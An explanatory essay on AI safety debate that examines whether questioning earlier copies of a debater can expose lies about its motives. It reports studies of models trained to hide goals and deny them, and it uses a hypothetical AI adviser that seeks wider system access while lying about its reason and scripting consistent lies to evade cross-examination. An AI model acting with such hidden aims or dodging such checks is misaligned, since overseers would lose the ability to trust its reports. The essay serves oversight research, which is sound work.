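# Testing an AI debater's stated intentions by questioning earlier copies of it

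## Why a debater's motives are hard to check

AI safety debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI debaters argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a judge who could never work out the answer alone could still tell which of two well-matched debaters had the better case, so that the judge's verdicts would teach the debaters to be truthful. Most research on debate deals with questions about the outside world, such as whether a proof holds or what happened in a story. A different problem arises when the debate is about why one of the debaters gave its advice and what it hopes to gain.

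### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning the debaters' chances of winning always add up to one, so neither gains by covering for the other. The same model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched.

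For instance, when two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, one says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that both debaters think decides the question, rather than a full list of each place's merits. That line ends at a fact simple enough for the judge to settle.

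The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a debater that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, and training should push both sides towards the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a further rule in the original proposal, under which the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. If the central claim holds, the best possible debaters would never lie under this rule. But the claim is a hypothesis, and Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

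"AI Safety via Debate" first tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could misreport a pixel. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels revealed. The same judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and could win if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. It seems that a lie is much easier to keep up when the liar can adapt it during the debate.

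The evidence that debate works with human judges and arguments in words is decent but not overwhelming. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser who argued for one answer did not help. Weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system being overseen, though success fell in all four games as that system grew stronger. The questions about digits and scientific topics had right answers that did not depend on any debater's motives.

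### What a short witness does

A lie is easiest to refute when there is a short witness, a brief piece of evidence that lets the judge check for itself that a claim is false. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. A judge working alone would have to try one prime after another, and wouldn't find a divisor until the twenty-third, 83. The opponent only has to write "83 × 97", and the judge can multiply the two numbers to confirm that the claim is false. The judge doesn't need to trust either debater or know how the opponent found the factors.

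Many false claims contain no obvious error that the judge can check at the start, but debate can produce one. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting all the primes below some enormous number. A debater that states a false total must also state a false total for at least one half of the range. The opponent points to the false half, and the debater has to split it again. After n rounds, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Similar reasoning underlies their theorem that debate with perfect play, before a judge capable only of quick (polynomial-time) computation, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge can decide the last step.

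Real debaters can't always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports on debates between people about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They give the simplified example of RSA-2048, a very large number that a standard test shows is not prime, although nobody knew its factors when they wrote. A liar claims that it has no prime factor below some size X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false, and a prime factor would be a short disproof of it, but the honest opponent can't find one. An opponent who could reliably say which claim was false would be able to factor the number.

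*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem for some claims. Under its protocol, a debater breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent either picks one to pursue or shows that the whole argument is too sensitive to its parts. Suppose a claim is true only if most papers in a field support it, and the debater lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the listed papers don't support it. An opponent that picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. With enough repetitions, honesty becomes the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. This is a strong result, but it covers only claims that can be broken down, in a stable way, into pieces that a human can judge.

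### Alice's reason

Suppose a firm asks an AI debater, Alice, where to keep its records. Alice advises moving them to service A instead of service B, and says her only reason is that A costs less over three years. Her opponent, Bob, says she prefers A because it would give her wider access to the firm's systems.

The judge can check the price by adding up thirty-six months of fees from the two price lists Bob produces. If Alice has the total wrong, the lists are enough to show it. The judge can probably check the access too, since the terms of each service will state what permissions an AI adviser gets. But if A is cheaper and also gives Alice wider access, as the debaters say, these documents don't show which of the two facts motivated her. Her statement about her reason is a motive claim, meaning a debater's statement about why it said or did something, or what it intends.

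Narrowing a claim down, as in the prime-counting debate, does little to settle a claim about motives. Alice can split hers into the claims that she compared the prices, that she would have recommended B if B had been cheaper, and that the access played no role. The price comparison may have left some trace in her written work, but the other two are still claims about her motives, and splitting them produces more such claims. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, and Alice's reason is hidden in much the same way.

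This problem is worse than the one with RSA-2048, because anyone who found a factor could show it to the judge, while Bob might know that Alice is lying and have no evidence to show. Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, and wrote that this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But the judge would still have only Bob's word for what he had found, and Bob has a strong incentive to accuse Alice whether or not she is lying.

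### Inner states and hypothetical choices

Whether Alice's claim is true may depend on a state inside the model, something in the computation that led to the advice. The judge cannot read such a state in the transcript. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a real model that closely resembles Alice. It learned to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, an invented cloud provider, and to deny doing so. It had no such goal with customers on the free tier, and one line in its instructions identified the customer's type. On held-out questions about chips, it recommended Bird Labs to business customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free customers. Under interrogation it denied having the goal every time (92 out of 92 and 90 out of 90), which was a lie with business customers and true with free customers.

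The researchers could also detect some of the lies with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They set the threshold to flag at most 2% of honest answers. The probe for the Bird Labs model caught 94% of its lies, but the median detection rate across eight models with hidden goals was 40%, and the rate for a model trained to underperform at mathematics was 5%. Seven of those models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which counts a statement as a lie when it is false and the speaker believes it to be false. On the paper's own set of such models, detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The newer probes are better, but a judge cannot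 check a probe score directly, as they could check a factor of 8,051 by division. The judge has to trust the people who trained the probe, and those people needed models whose secrets they already knew.

Alice's claim can also be about what she would do if the facts were different. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

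The obvious test for the two services is to suppose that B gave Alice the same access as A. If access was all she cared about, she would then have no preference. Still advising A would not clear her, though, because she may want both the saving and the access, and A would still be cheaper. Ward and colleagues allow for such mixed reasons by looking for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the other action just as good. They count every outcome in that set as intended. The judge would therefore also need to know what Alice would do if B cost the same as A but gave less access, and then work through the other differences between the services. Ten differences make 1,023 possible sets, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

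Bob could ask for a trial in which the same model gets a version of the case where B is cheaper, to see whether it still picks A. If it did, that would badly undermine Alice's claim, and such a trial is probably the closest thing to a short witness that a claim about motives will get. But it would show only what the model does in a different case. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 would translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have changed what the model took the text to be about, or which of its goals took priority.

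### What the judge wants to know

The firm might want its judge to determine three things that are easy to confuse: whether the advice is good, whether Alice is lying about her reason, and what her real reason is.

A debater's honesty is separate from its accuracy. Alice may be right that A is the better service even if she wants it for the access, and she may be honest but have misread the price list. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked models about a fact under pressure to say something false, then asked again in a neutral way to find out what each model believed. They counted a mismatch between the two answers as a lie, whether or not the belief was correct. Among the models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. A judge that finds Alice well informed about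 prices has therefore learned little about her honesty. The judge also can't easily use the benchmark's neutral questioning, because a debater that wants to win is under pressure every time someone asks about its motives.

Proof that Alice lied about her reason would not establish Bob's version either. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the machine trades and denies it, without any aim of misleading anyone. In the same way, price might not be Alice's only reason, and yet the rest of the story might have nothing to do with access. Perhaps she leans towards A because its name came up more often in her training data. Bob has to show that her account is false and then, separately, that his is true. (All this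 supposes that Alice has a settled reason at all, which is open to dispute.)

Even if A really is the better service, Alice's motives matter to the firm because Alice will advise it again. If Alice wants access, it will keep looking for ways to get it, including on questions where the cheaper option is not the safer one. Another reason comes from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which points out that a debate can verify the right proposition while the choice and framing of truthful evidence steer the judge's later decisions. Alice could be right about every invoice and still have chosen price as the topic to keep the firm from looking at permissions.

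Barnes and Christiano describe a cross-examination rule that may give Bob evidence to show the judge. Bob can question an earlier copy of Alice, the same model restored to an earlier point in the debate, and quote its answers. If one copy says that access never came up and another says that she considered it and set it aside, the judge can see that the two answers cannot both be true. This contradiction is short, and the judge can check it without trusting Bob. But it is between two things Alice said, and the dispute is about why she said them, so it is unclear whether such contradictions can make up for the lack of a witness to her motives.

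## How a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent

The cross-examination rule came from debates about physics, in which nobody's motives were in dispute. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play the two debaters, as stand-ins for AI systems that know far more than the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, in which one player honestly defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges who didn't understand the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes.

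Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest players ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with other questions. The team then made the players argue in short claims and narrowed each round to a single disputed claim. But a short claim can mean several things, and dishonest players exploited this.

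### The iceberg's displacement

One debate concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest player's argument had two steps. The first was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases. The second was that this increase makes water spill over the edge.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first step is true, because more of the ice ends up under water. But the second step doesn't follow, because the ice has only filled space the bubble used to occupy. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the second step follows but the first is false. The dishonest player could switch between these definitions, saying the word meant only the ice when the honest player attacked the first step, and both the ice and the air when the honest player attacked the second.

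The judge couldn't just punish vagueness, because the 250-character limit on each argument sometimes forced the honest player to be vague too. The honest player could try to explain the switch of meaning, but such explanations were hard for judges to follow and didn't work reliably. Barnes and colleagues listed several more readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg" and expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

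The experiment with handwritten digits had shown that a liar does much worse when it has to commit in advance. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that she first thought of making debaters start by writing down every claim they would need. This was hopeless because nobody can prepare for every line of attack. Christiano mentioned the problem to a colleague, Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested questioning an earlier copy of the debater, which doesn't know what happened later in the debate.

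### The procedure

In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims and then raise objections to each other's. A debater can concede an objection or contest it, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate mainly on the last and narrowest dispute. In place of an argument, a debater may cross-examine:

1. The debater chooses something that its opponent wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
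2. It writes a question of at most 200 characters.
3. The system restores the opponent as it was directly after writing the chosen text.
4. This earlier copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The debater can ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.
6. The chosen question and answer go into the transcript where the argument would have gone, with a note of who was under cross-examination.

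The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the only extra time the judge spends is on reading the exchange that the debater quotes. The copies can't communicate with one another. The rule also defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant just after writing it.

The copy doesn't know which step of its argument the questioning debater later attacked, so when the debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy can't tell which answer will be convenient later. A dishonest copy must either settle on one meaning, which exposes the weak step, or risk giving conflicting answers.

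### Primes between 5 and 10

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest player says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. After one round of narrowing, the players disagree about whether there are four or five primes up to 10. The dishonest player splits the five into three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each count sounds right by itself, and the word "between" makes it easy to miss that 5 is counted twice.

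Before objecting, the honest player asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The answer is greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest player objects to the claim that there are two, which the judge can check. If the answer had included 5, the two ranges would have overlapped, so the honest player would have attacked the addition instead.

The dishonest player never contradicts itself in this example. Cross-examination makes its claim precise, and arithmetic then shows that the claim is false. Questioning can also make a claim about motives more precise, but the judge can't then check it with arithmetic. For example, Bob could ask a copy of Alice what she meant when she said that cost was her "only reason", and the copy might reply that she would have recommended service B if B had been cheaper. To expose a false claim about motives, cross-examination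 will probably have to rely mainly on contradictions.

### Stand-ins for human debaters

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier moment, so the team devised two substitutes. In the first, backtracking, if an answer surprises the questioner, the players return to the round where the disputed statement appeared, the debater who made it settles on an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing player could keep sending the debate back.

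The second substitute uses teams of two. The original player's teammate, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only as far as the disputed statement and then says what it meant. The questioner's teammate sees this answer beside the original player's and wins the debate by identifying which came from the absent teammate. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this version when they described it. A commenter pointed out that, even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team might issue a challenge as soon as it thought its chance of persuading the judge was below 50%, since blind guessing would win half the time.

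Several practical examples led the team to think cross-examination was promising, but these are weaker evidence than a comparison of win rates with and without the rule would be. The team also thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. In August 2020, Barnes was advertising for people good at physics and deception to play dishonest debaters against trained honest ones. None of this tested claims about motives. The experimenters already knew why the dishonest player defended a wrong answer, because they had told the player to do so.

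### Restoring a language model

Restoring a language model is much easier. The model computes each reply from its weights (the numbers set by training) and its context (the text it takes as input). To get an earlier copy, the operator keeps the same weights and deletes from the context everything after the chosen statement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that one can run several copies of a model or, more efficiently, query the same model with previous debate messages removed. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so ten copies with the same context can give ten different answers.

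An older training checkpoint, by contrast, is a saved set of weights from an earlier stage of training, and later training may have changed the model's knowledge and preferences. Suppose a month-old checkpoint of Alice says that it would never weigh its own access when giving advice, while today's Alice admits that she does. Both answers could be true, because she may have picked up the preference in between. Questioning the checkpoint might help the developers find out when that happened, but it can't reveal why today's Alice recommended service A.

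The wording in some sources can cause this confusion. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) proposes letting debaters cross-examine "previous versions of the other model", which might suggest checkpoints, but its diagram shows Bob questioning Alice as she was two moves earlier in the same debate.

Even with the same weights, an earlier copy can have different aims if it has lost part of its context. The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote Bird Labs did so only when a line in its instructions identified a business customer. If the operator cut that line along with the debate, the copy would presumably have no such goal and would be truthful in denying it. A fair test of Alice has to keep everything she had seen when she gave her advice.

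Deciding how much to delete becomes difficult in a later version of the rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the risks of advanced AI, lets a debater erase its opponent's memory of the current debate at any point and then ask whether some proposition is true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the opponent is penalized if it contradicts that answer. This is meant to stop a debater from calling a proposition true in one line of argument and false in another.

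In this version, the questioner asks for a verdict on a proposition, whereas the 2019 rules let the questioner ask for any clarification. This works well enough for "the total displacement increases", which is true or false regardless of what the debaters have said. But "access played no part in my advice" makes little sense to a copy that has no memory of giving any advice. Such a copy could say which service it would choose now, but that would be a prediction about a new choice. For questions about motives, the erasure must leave the copy's memory of the advice intact.

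Bob also has to decide which of Alice's statements to go back to. Suppose she recommended service A first and gave cost as her only reason a round later. A copy from just after the recommendation seems the better one to question, because it hasn't yet had to explain its choice in public, while a copy from after the second statement can repeat the reason already given. Bob would probably do best to open by asking why it chose A, because mentioning access would reveal what he suspects.

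### Whether the copy keeps its private reasoning

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, and a debate could hide this text from the judge. The 2019 rules don't mention such reasoning, but they require the copy to be the debater at the time it wrote the statement, which suggests that the copy should have that reasoning too. The human version with teams of two also supports this. Players could write private notes about what they meant, which both debaters could see but the judge could not, and the absent teammate read those notes before answering.

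Keeping the notes makes sense for questions about the meaning of "iceberg", since they may contain the definition. The case for keeping them is less clear for questions about motives. Suppose that before giving her advice, Alice wrote in her private notes that service A would also give her wider access and that she should mention only the price. A copy with these notes knows what Alice was thinking, at least as far as she wrote it down, so if it denies any interest in access, it is lying and not just mistaken. But the copy can also learn from the notes which lie to tell, and since every copy has the same notes, their answers will probably agree.

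If the operator deletes the reasoning, a copy sees only the advice and has to work out why it gave that advice. Without the reasoning to follow, a dishonest copy might admit to wanting access or make up a different excuse, so Bob has a better chance of finding a contradiction. But honest copies have to guess as well. One might say it was thinking about price and another that it was thinking about reliability, without either lying. Deleting the reasoning would probably produce more contradictions but make each one weaker evidence of dishonesty.

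A comment below the 2019 writeup uses a word-guessing game to show what private notes can and can't do. One player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it, but the first player can cheat by switching to a new word whenever the guesser gets close. If a teammate must read the first player's notes and name the word, the player has to write one down and stick to it. Asking the teammate only whether a word exists is a much weaker check, because the player could write that there is no word but that the teammate should pretend there is.

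Alice could use the same trick if her copy were asked only whether access mattered to her, true or false. She would just need to write in her notes that it should say no. She would need a much fuller script if the copy were asked which permissions she looked at and when she compared the prices. Even then, if her real reason never appeared in her written reasoning, the copy couldn't find it in the saved text.

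Bob may be able to predict his opponent's answers, which would help him choose his questions. Barnes assumed that the two debaters would be copies of one model and would share activations as well as weights, so that each could make such predictions about the other. This is a strong assumption in practice. Another comment on the writeup objected that two copies of a model, each working on its own side of the argument, might not have access to what the other had worked out.

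### A new use for the rule

Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to deal with ambiguity in arguments, and a year later Barnes and Christiano still listed it as the solution to that problem. Testing what a debater says about its own motives is a new use, and success on questions about icebergs would not show that cross-examination works for this purpose.

Barnes hoped that debate in general could expose motives. She described to Filan a case in which one model recommends a plan and its critic replies that the real reason is the power the plan would give that model. The judge would reject the plan if the critic could "substantiate that claim somehow". She did not say that questioning earlier copies would supply the proof. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* comes closer to that idea by combining cross-examination with transparency tools (methods for inspecting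 a model's internal workings) and rewarding a debater for finding signs of deception in an earlier copy of its opponent. But the evidence of a bad motive would then come from inspecting the copy, not from its answers to questions.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which debating language models question earlier copies of each other about what they said. Google DeepMind's 2025 document reviews earlier debate experiments and describes none that used this kind of questioning.

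Some experiments have allowed questions to the live debaters, but not to earlier copies of them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), one format let the judge ask either debater for clarification during the debate. A live debater knows everything said so far and can fit its answer to it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) left this format out because it had brought no improvement with a human judge. That result has little bearing on questioning earlier copies, whose advantage is that they don't know what came later.

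More recent debate experiments have mostly consisted of exchanges of arguments. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns, with both writing at the same time, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used speeches by a proposer and a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained language models through debate on mathematics problems with known answers. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, discusses a training project in which critics learned to save their best point for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. Its author, a former competitive debater, proposed revisiting Barnes's 2020 work with today's reasoning models.

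Mathematical work on debate uses cross-examination mostly to prove which problems a debate can settle, and it sometimes uses the copies for purposes other than finding out what a statement meant. In one protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. The result is random as long as either number is, so one debater can't rig it alone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* builds on the same protocol.

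Outside debate, *Cross-Examiner* (2025) generates follow-up questions meant to expose contradictions between a model's explanation of an answer and its other behaviour. Bob wants to question Alice in a similar way, but the model questioned in *Cross-Examiner* is not competing against an opponent.

The closest test with language models is probably *Lying to Win* (2026), which uses a guessing game much like the one in the comment on the 2019 writeup. The model has an object in mind and answers questions about its attributes until between three and five candidates remain. The researchers then clone the whole conversation, including the model's instructions and reasoning, once for each candidate, and ask in each copy whether that candidate is the object. A truthful model should say yes in exactly one copy. If it says no in all of them, its answers cannot all be true, and the researchers count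 this as deception.

They argue that any difference between the answers must reflect the model's own choice and not random noise, because every thread starts from the same context. This seems too strong, since two runs from the same context can differ by chance. A model that had never settled on an object could also deny every candidate without any plan to deceive. The cloned reasoning would help if it included the object's name, because a copy that then denied that object would be contradicting the reasoning.

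The guessing game also depends on a rule that exactly one of the remaining candidates must be right, and no such rule applies to motives. Bob could clone Alice into five threads and ask each copy about a different hidden motive, such as wider access or a habit picked up in training. She could deny all five without contradicting herself, because the real reason might be the one she gave at the start or one Bob hadn't thought of.

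## The view that a contradiction can replace the missing witness

Someone hopeful about cross-examination could reply that Bob only has to find a question to which Alice's copies give conflicting answers, and doesn't have to guess her motive. On this view, a contradiction shows that a claim about motive is false, just as the factor 83 shows that 8,051 is not prime.

This view rests on an argument that Barnes and Christiano made about physics puzzles and long computations. Nobody seems to have worked out that argument in detail for motives, so a defender of the view has to borrow it from those cases.

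### Commit or contradict

Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination leaves a dishonest debater with two options. It can decide every detail of its argument before the debate, in which case its opponent can go straight to the detail that is wrong. Or it can leave some details open, in which case copies that can't consult one another will fill them in differently, and the opponent can quote the conflicting answers to the judge.

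In the iceberg debate, the honest player would quote the copies' most common answer about what "the iceberg" means and attack the step that fails under that meaning. The remaining possibility, which Barnes discussed with Filan, is that the copies pick their answers at random, in which case the opponent can ask several times and get both answers.

A copy might also refuse to answer, or object to the question's wording. Barnes and colleagues reply that the opponent can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal. A debater that wouldn't say whether a claim was true can't rest its argument on that claim later. If Alice's copies keep objecting to being asked whether access mattered, she can hardly tell the judge afterwards that access played no part.

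If the judge penalizes contradictions, training should also favour honesty, because honesty should be the easier way to win. An honest debater can answer every question by reporting what it believes, without knowing what its other copies have said, while a dishonest debater has to invent answers that fit together. This assumes that honest copies give matching answers, which is more plausible for factual questions, such as those about icebergs, than for questions about motives.

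### What PSPACE and NEXP mean

Barnes and colleagues support the argument with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Debate alone can settle any problem in PSPACE, and adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes PSPACE and which most researchers believe is larger.

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length n of the question, such as n² or n³. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves, since a computer can try every line of play and reuse the same memory for each. Debate alone can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could search every possible debate in the same way and work out which side wins with perfect play.

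NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. When the answer to a problem in this class is yes, a proof, or witness, exists, but it can be exponentially long and take exponentially many steps to check. For a 100-bit question, it might be 2¹⁰⁰ bits long, or about 10³⁰. The factor 83 is a short witness, but a problem in NEXP may have only a witness that nobody could ever read, and cross-examination lets the judge use it anyway.

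This works because the opponent can ask a copy about any small part of the proof. The copy doesn't know which other parts the opponent has asked about, so its only safe course is to answer as if the whole proof already existed.

Complexity theorists have known since 1991 that a judge can gain this power by questioning two provers who can't communicate, as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. But the 1991 proof turns the problem into algebra, which doesn't work when a step depends on a person's opinion. Cross-examination makes the debaters compete instead, and its proof still holds when the judge is a black box that answers questions.

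A proposal can reach a complexity class even if people can't check the model's answers. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that a proposal reaches a class if a person who knew that the model was playing optimally could trust its answer to any problem in that class. A commenter objected that real machines can't solve problems this hard, so they can't play optimally, and an argument about optimal play doesn't establish that a trained system is safe. Another commenter replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful.

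Barnes largely accepted the objection. She told Filan that the proof assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, which she called "totally unreasonable". The theorem is good support for the logic of questioning copies, but weak evidence about whether a real debater like Alice would get caught.

### A computation too long to write down

Barnes and colleagues use the example of a very long computation to explain how the copies help. Suppose, for instance, that a computer with a million bits of memory runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. The judge can read only a few hundred characters. A dishonest debater gives a false description of the memory's final contents.

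If the memory held only a few bits, repeated halving would be enough, as in the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater would have to state what the memory contained halfway through, and 40 rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to a single step.

With a million bits, the dishonest debater can describe the halfway state only loosely, perhaps as "most of the list is in order". Many exact states fit that description, so, as in the iceberg trick, the dishonest debater can change which one it claims to have meant. It can claim a state that really does follow from the start when the honest debater attacks the first half, and a different state that leads to the false ending when the honest debater attacks the second.

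In the first round, the honest debater can still work out which half is wrong. In the example, only one halfway state follows from the start and only one leads to the false ending. These differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit and then chooses which half to attack. But a round or two later, both ends of the disputed stretch are also described only loosely. There can then be exponentially many possible readings, and no practical number of questions to the live debater will show which half is wrong.

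Cross-examination gets round this by going back to a copy from the start of the game:

1. The honest debater considers what such a copy would say if someone asked it for any single bit of the memory at any step. Suppose that for every bit there is one answer, its usual answer, that it gives more than half the time.
2. Together, the usual answers amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The record ends in a false state, so at least one of its steps must be wrong.
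3. The honest debater knows the usual answers, because both debaters are copies of one model. It steers the debate to a wrong step by always choosing the half that contains one.
4. The debate ends with a dispute over that step, which involves only a few bits. If the live debater gives the usual answers for them, the judge can see that the step breaks the computer's rules.
5. If the live debater changes a bit to make the step come out right, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the game for that bit. They don't know that anybody has changed it.

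Each copy gives the usual answer with a probability above one half, so ten questions have a more than 99.9% chance of producing at least one answer that conflicts with the live debater's. The liar therefore loses either way. Barnes and colleagues explicitly describe only the case in which the copy leans one way on every bit. But if its answers to some question are evenly split, asking ten times will almost certainly produce both answers.

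The judge can settle the last step because the computer's rules are public. Alice's motives may offer no outside check of this kind.

### Later theorems that use the same word

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formally defined cross-examination in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The judge can also read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it.

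The theorem does not assume that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. It covers any calculation that takes T steps, including steps that require human judgement. An honest debater must do work proportional to T log T, which is only a little more than running the calculation. The judge's work is proportional to log T times the length of one question to the human, and the number of these questions does not depend on T.

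In the matching theorem without cross-examination, the judge's work also grows with the amount of memory the calculation uses, which caused the problem in the million-bit example. Making the debaters more realistic limits the theorem to calculations whose full written record a person could check, given enough time.

In the proof, one debater writes out the whole calculation, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Nobody questions an earlier copy. The proof relies on the judge being able to read just a small part of a long record, so it gives little support to the idea that copies of a liar will contradict one another.

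*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for this procedure of writing out a computation and pointing to an error. It shows that if a circuit with m logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. This saves the judge a lot of time, but it has no bearing on what earlier copies would say, and the method can solve only roughly the same problems as debate alone.

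The older meaning is still in use. The research programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Barnes and Christiano's rule among the debate protocols that complexity theorists might improve.

### How many questions it takes

Bob's chance of getting a contradiction depends on how firmly the copies hold to one answer. Suppose each copy says yes to a question with probability p, independently of the others. All n copies say yes with probability pⁿ, and all n say no with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case Bob gets both answers, so his chance of a contradiction is

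1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that a copy says yes | Chance of both answers from ten questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 299 |
| 1 | 0% | no number is enough |

The 2019 rules' limit of about ten questions is enough to catch a debater that makes up its answers on the spot, but much less useful against one that nearly always tells the same story. Bob could ask hundreds of times, since the questioning takes none of the judge's time, but even that fails if the copies always give the same answer.

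The formula also depends on the model's answers having some randomness. If the operator sets the model to always choose the most likely next word, all copies with the same context should give the same answer, whether or not Alice is lying. Bob would then have to look for conflicts between answers to different questions. For instance, her copies might always say she never opened the page on permissions, yet always describe its contents in detail.

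The 2019 rules also count each quoted exchange (one question and one answer) as an argument, so Bob would need two arguments to show the judge two conflicting copies. He would need only one to quote a copy against something Alice has already said in the debate. If a copy repeats her official line with probability p, the chance that at least one of n copies departs from it is 1 − pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is again about 65%.

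This arithmetic is the same whether or not the copies are lying. An honest model that answers carelessly one time in ten will produce contradictions as often as a liar that slips up one time in ten.

### What Alice's split answers prove

Suppose service A costs $36,000 over three years and service B costs $38,000. Bob restores ten copies of Alice to the moment just after her recommendation. He asks each copy which service she would recommend if B cost 10% less and nothing else changed. B would then cost $34,200, less than A, so she should recommend B if cost is her only reason. Six copies say B and four say A.

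If there is a fact about what Alice would have recommended, the contradiction proves only that at least one of these answers is false. If Bob had compared copies from different points in the debate, or a copy with the live Alice, both answers might have been true at the time, because her preference could have changed in between.

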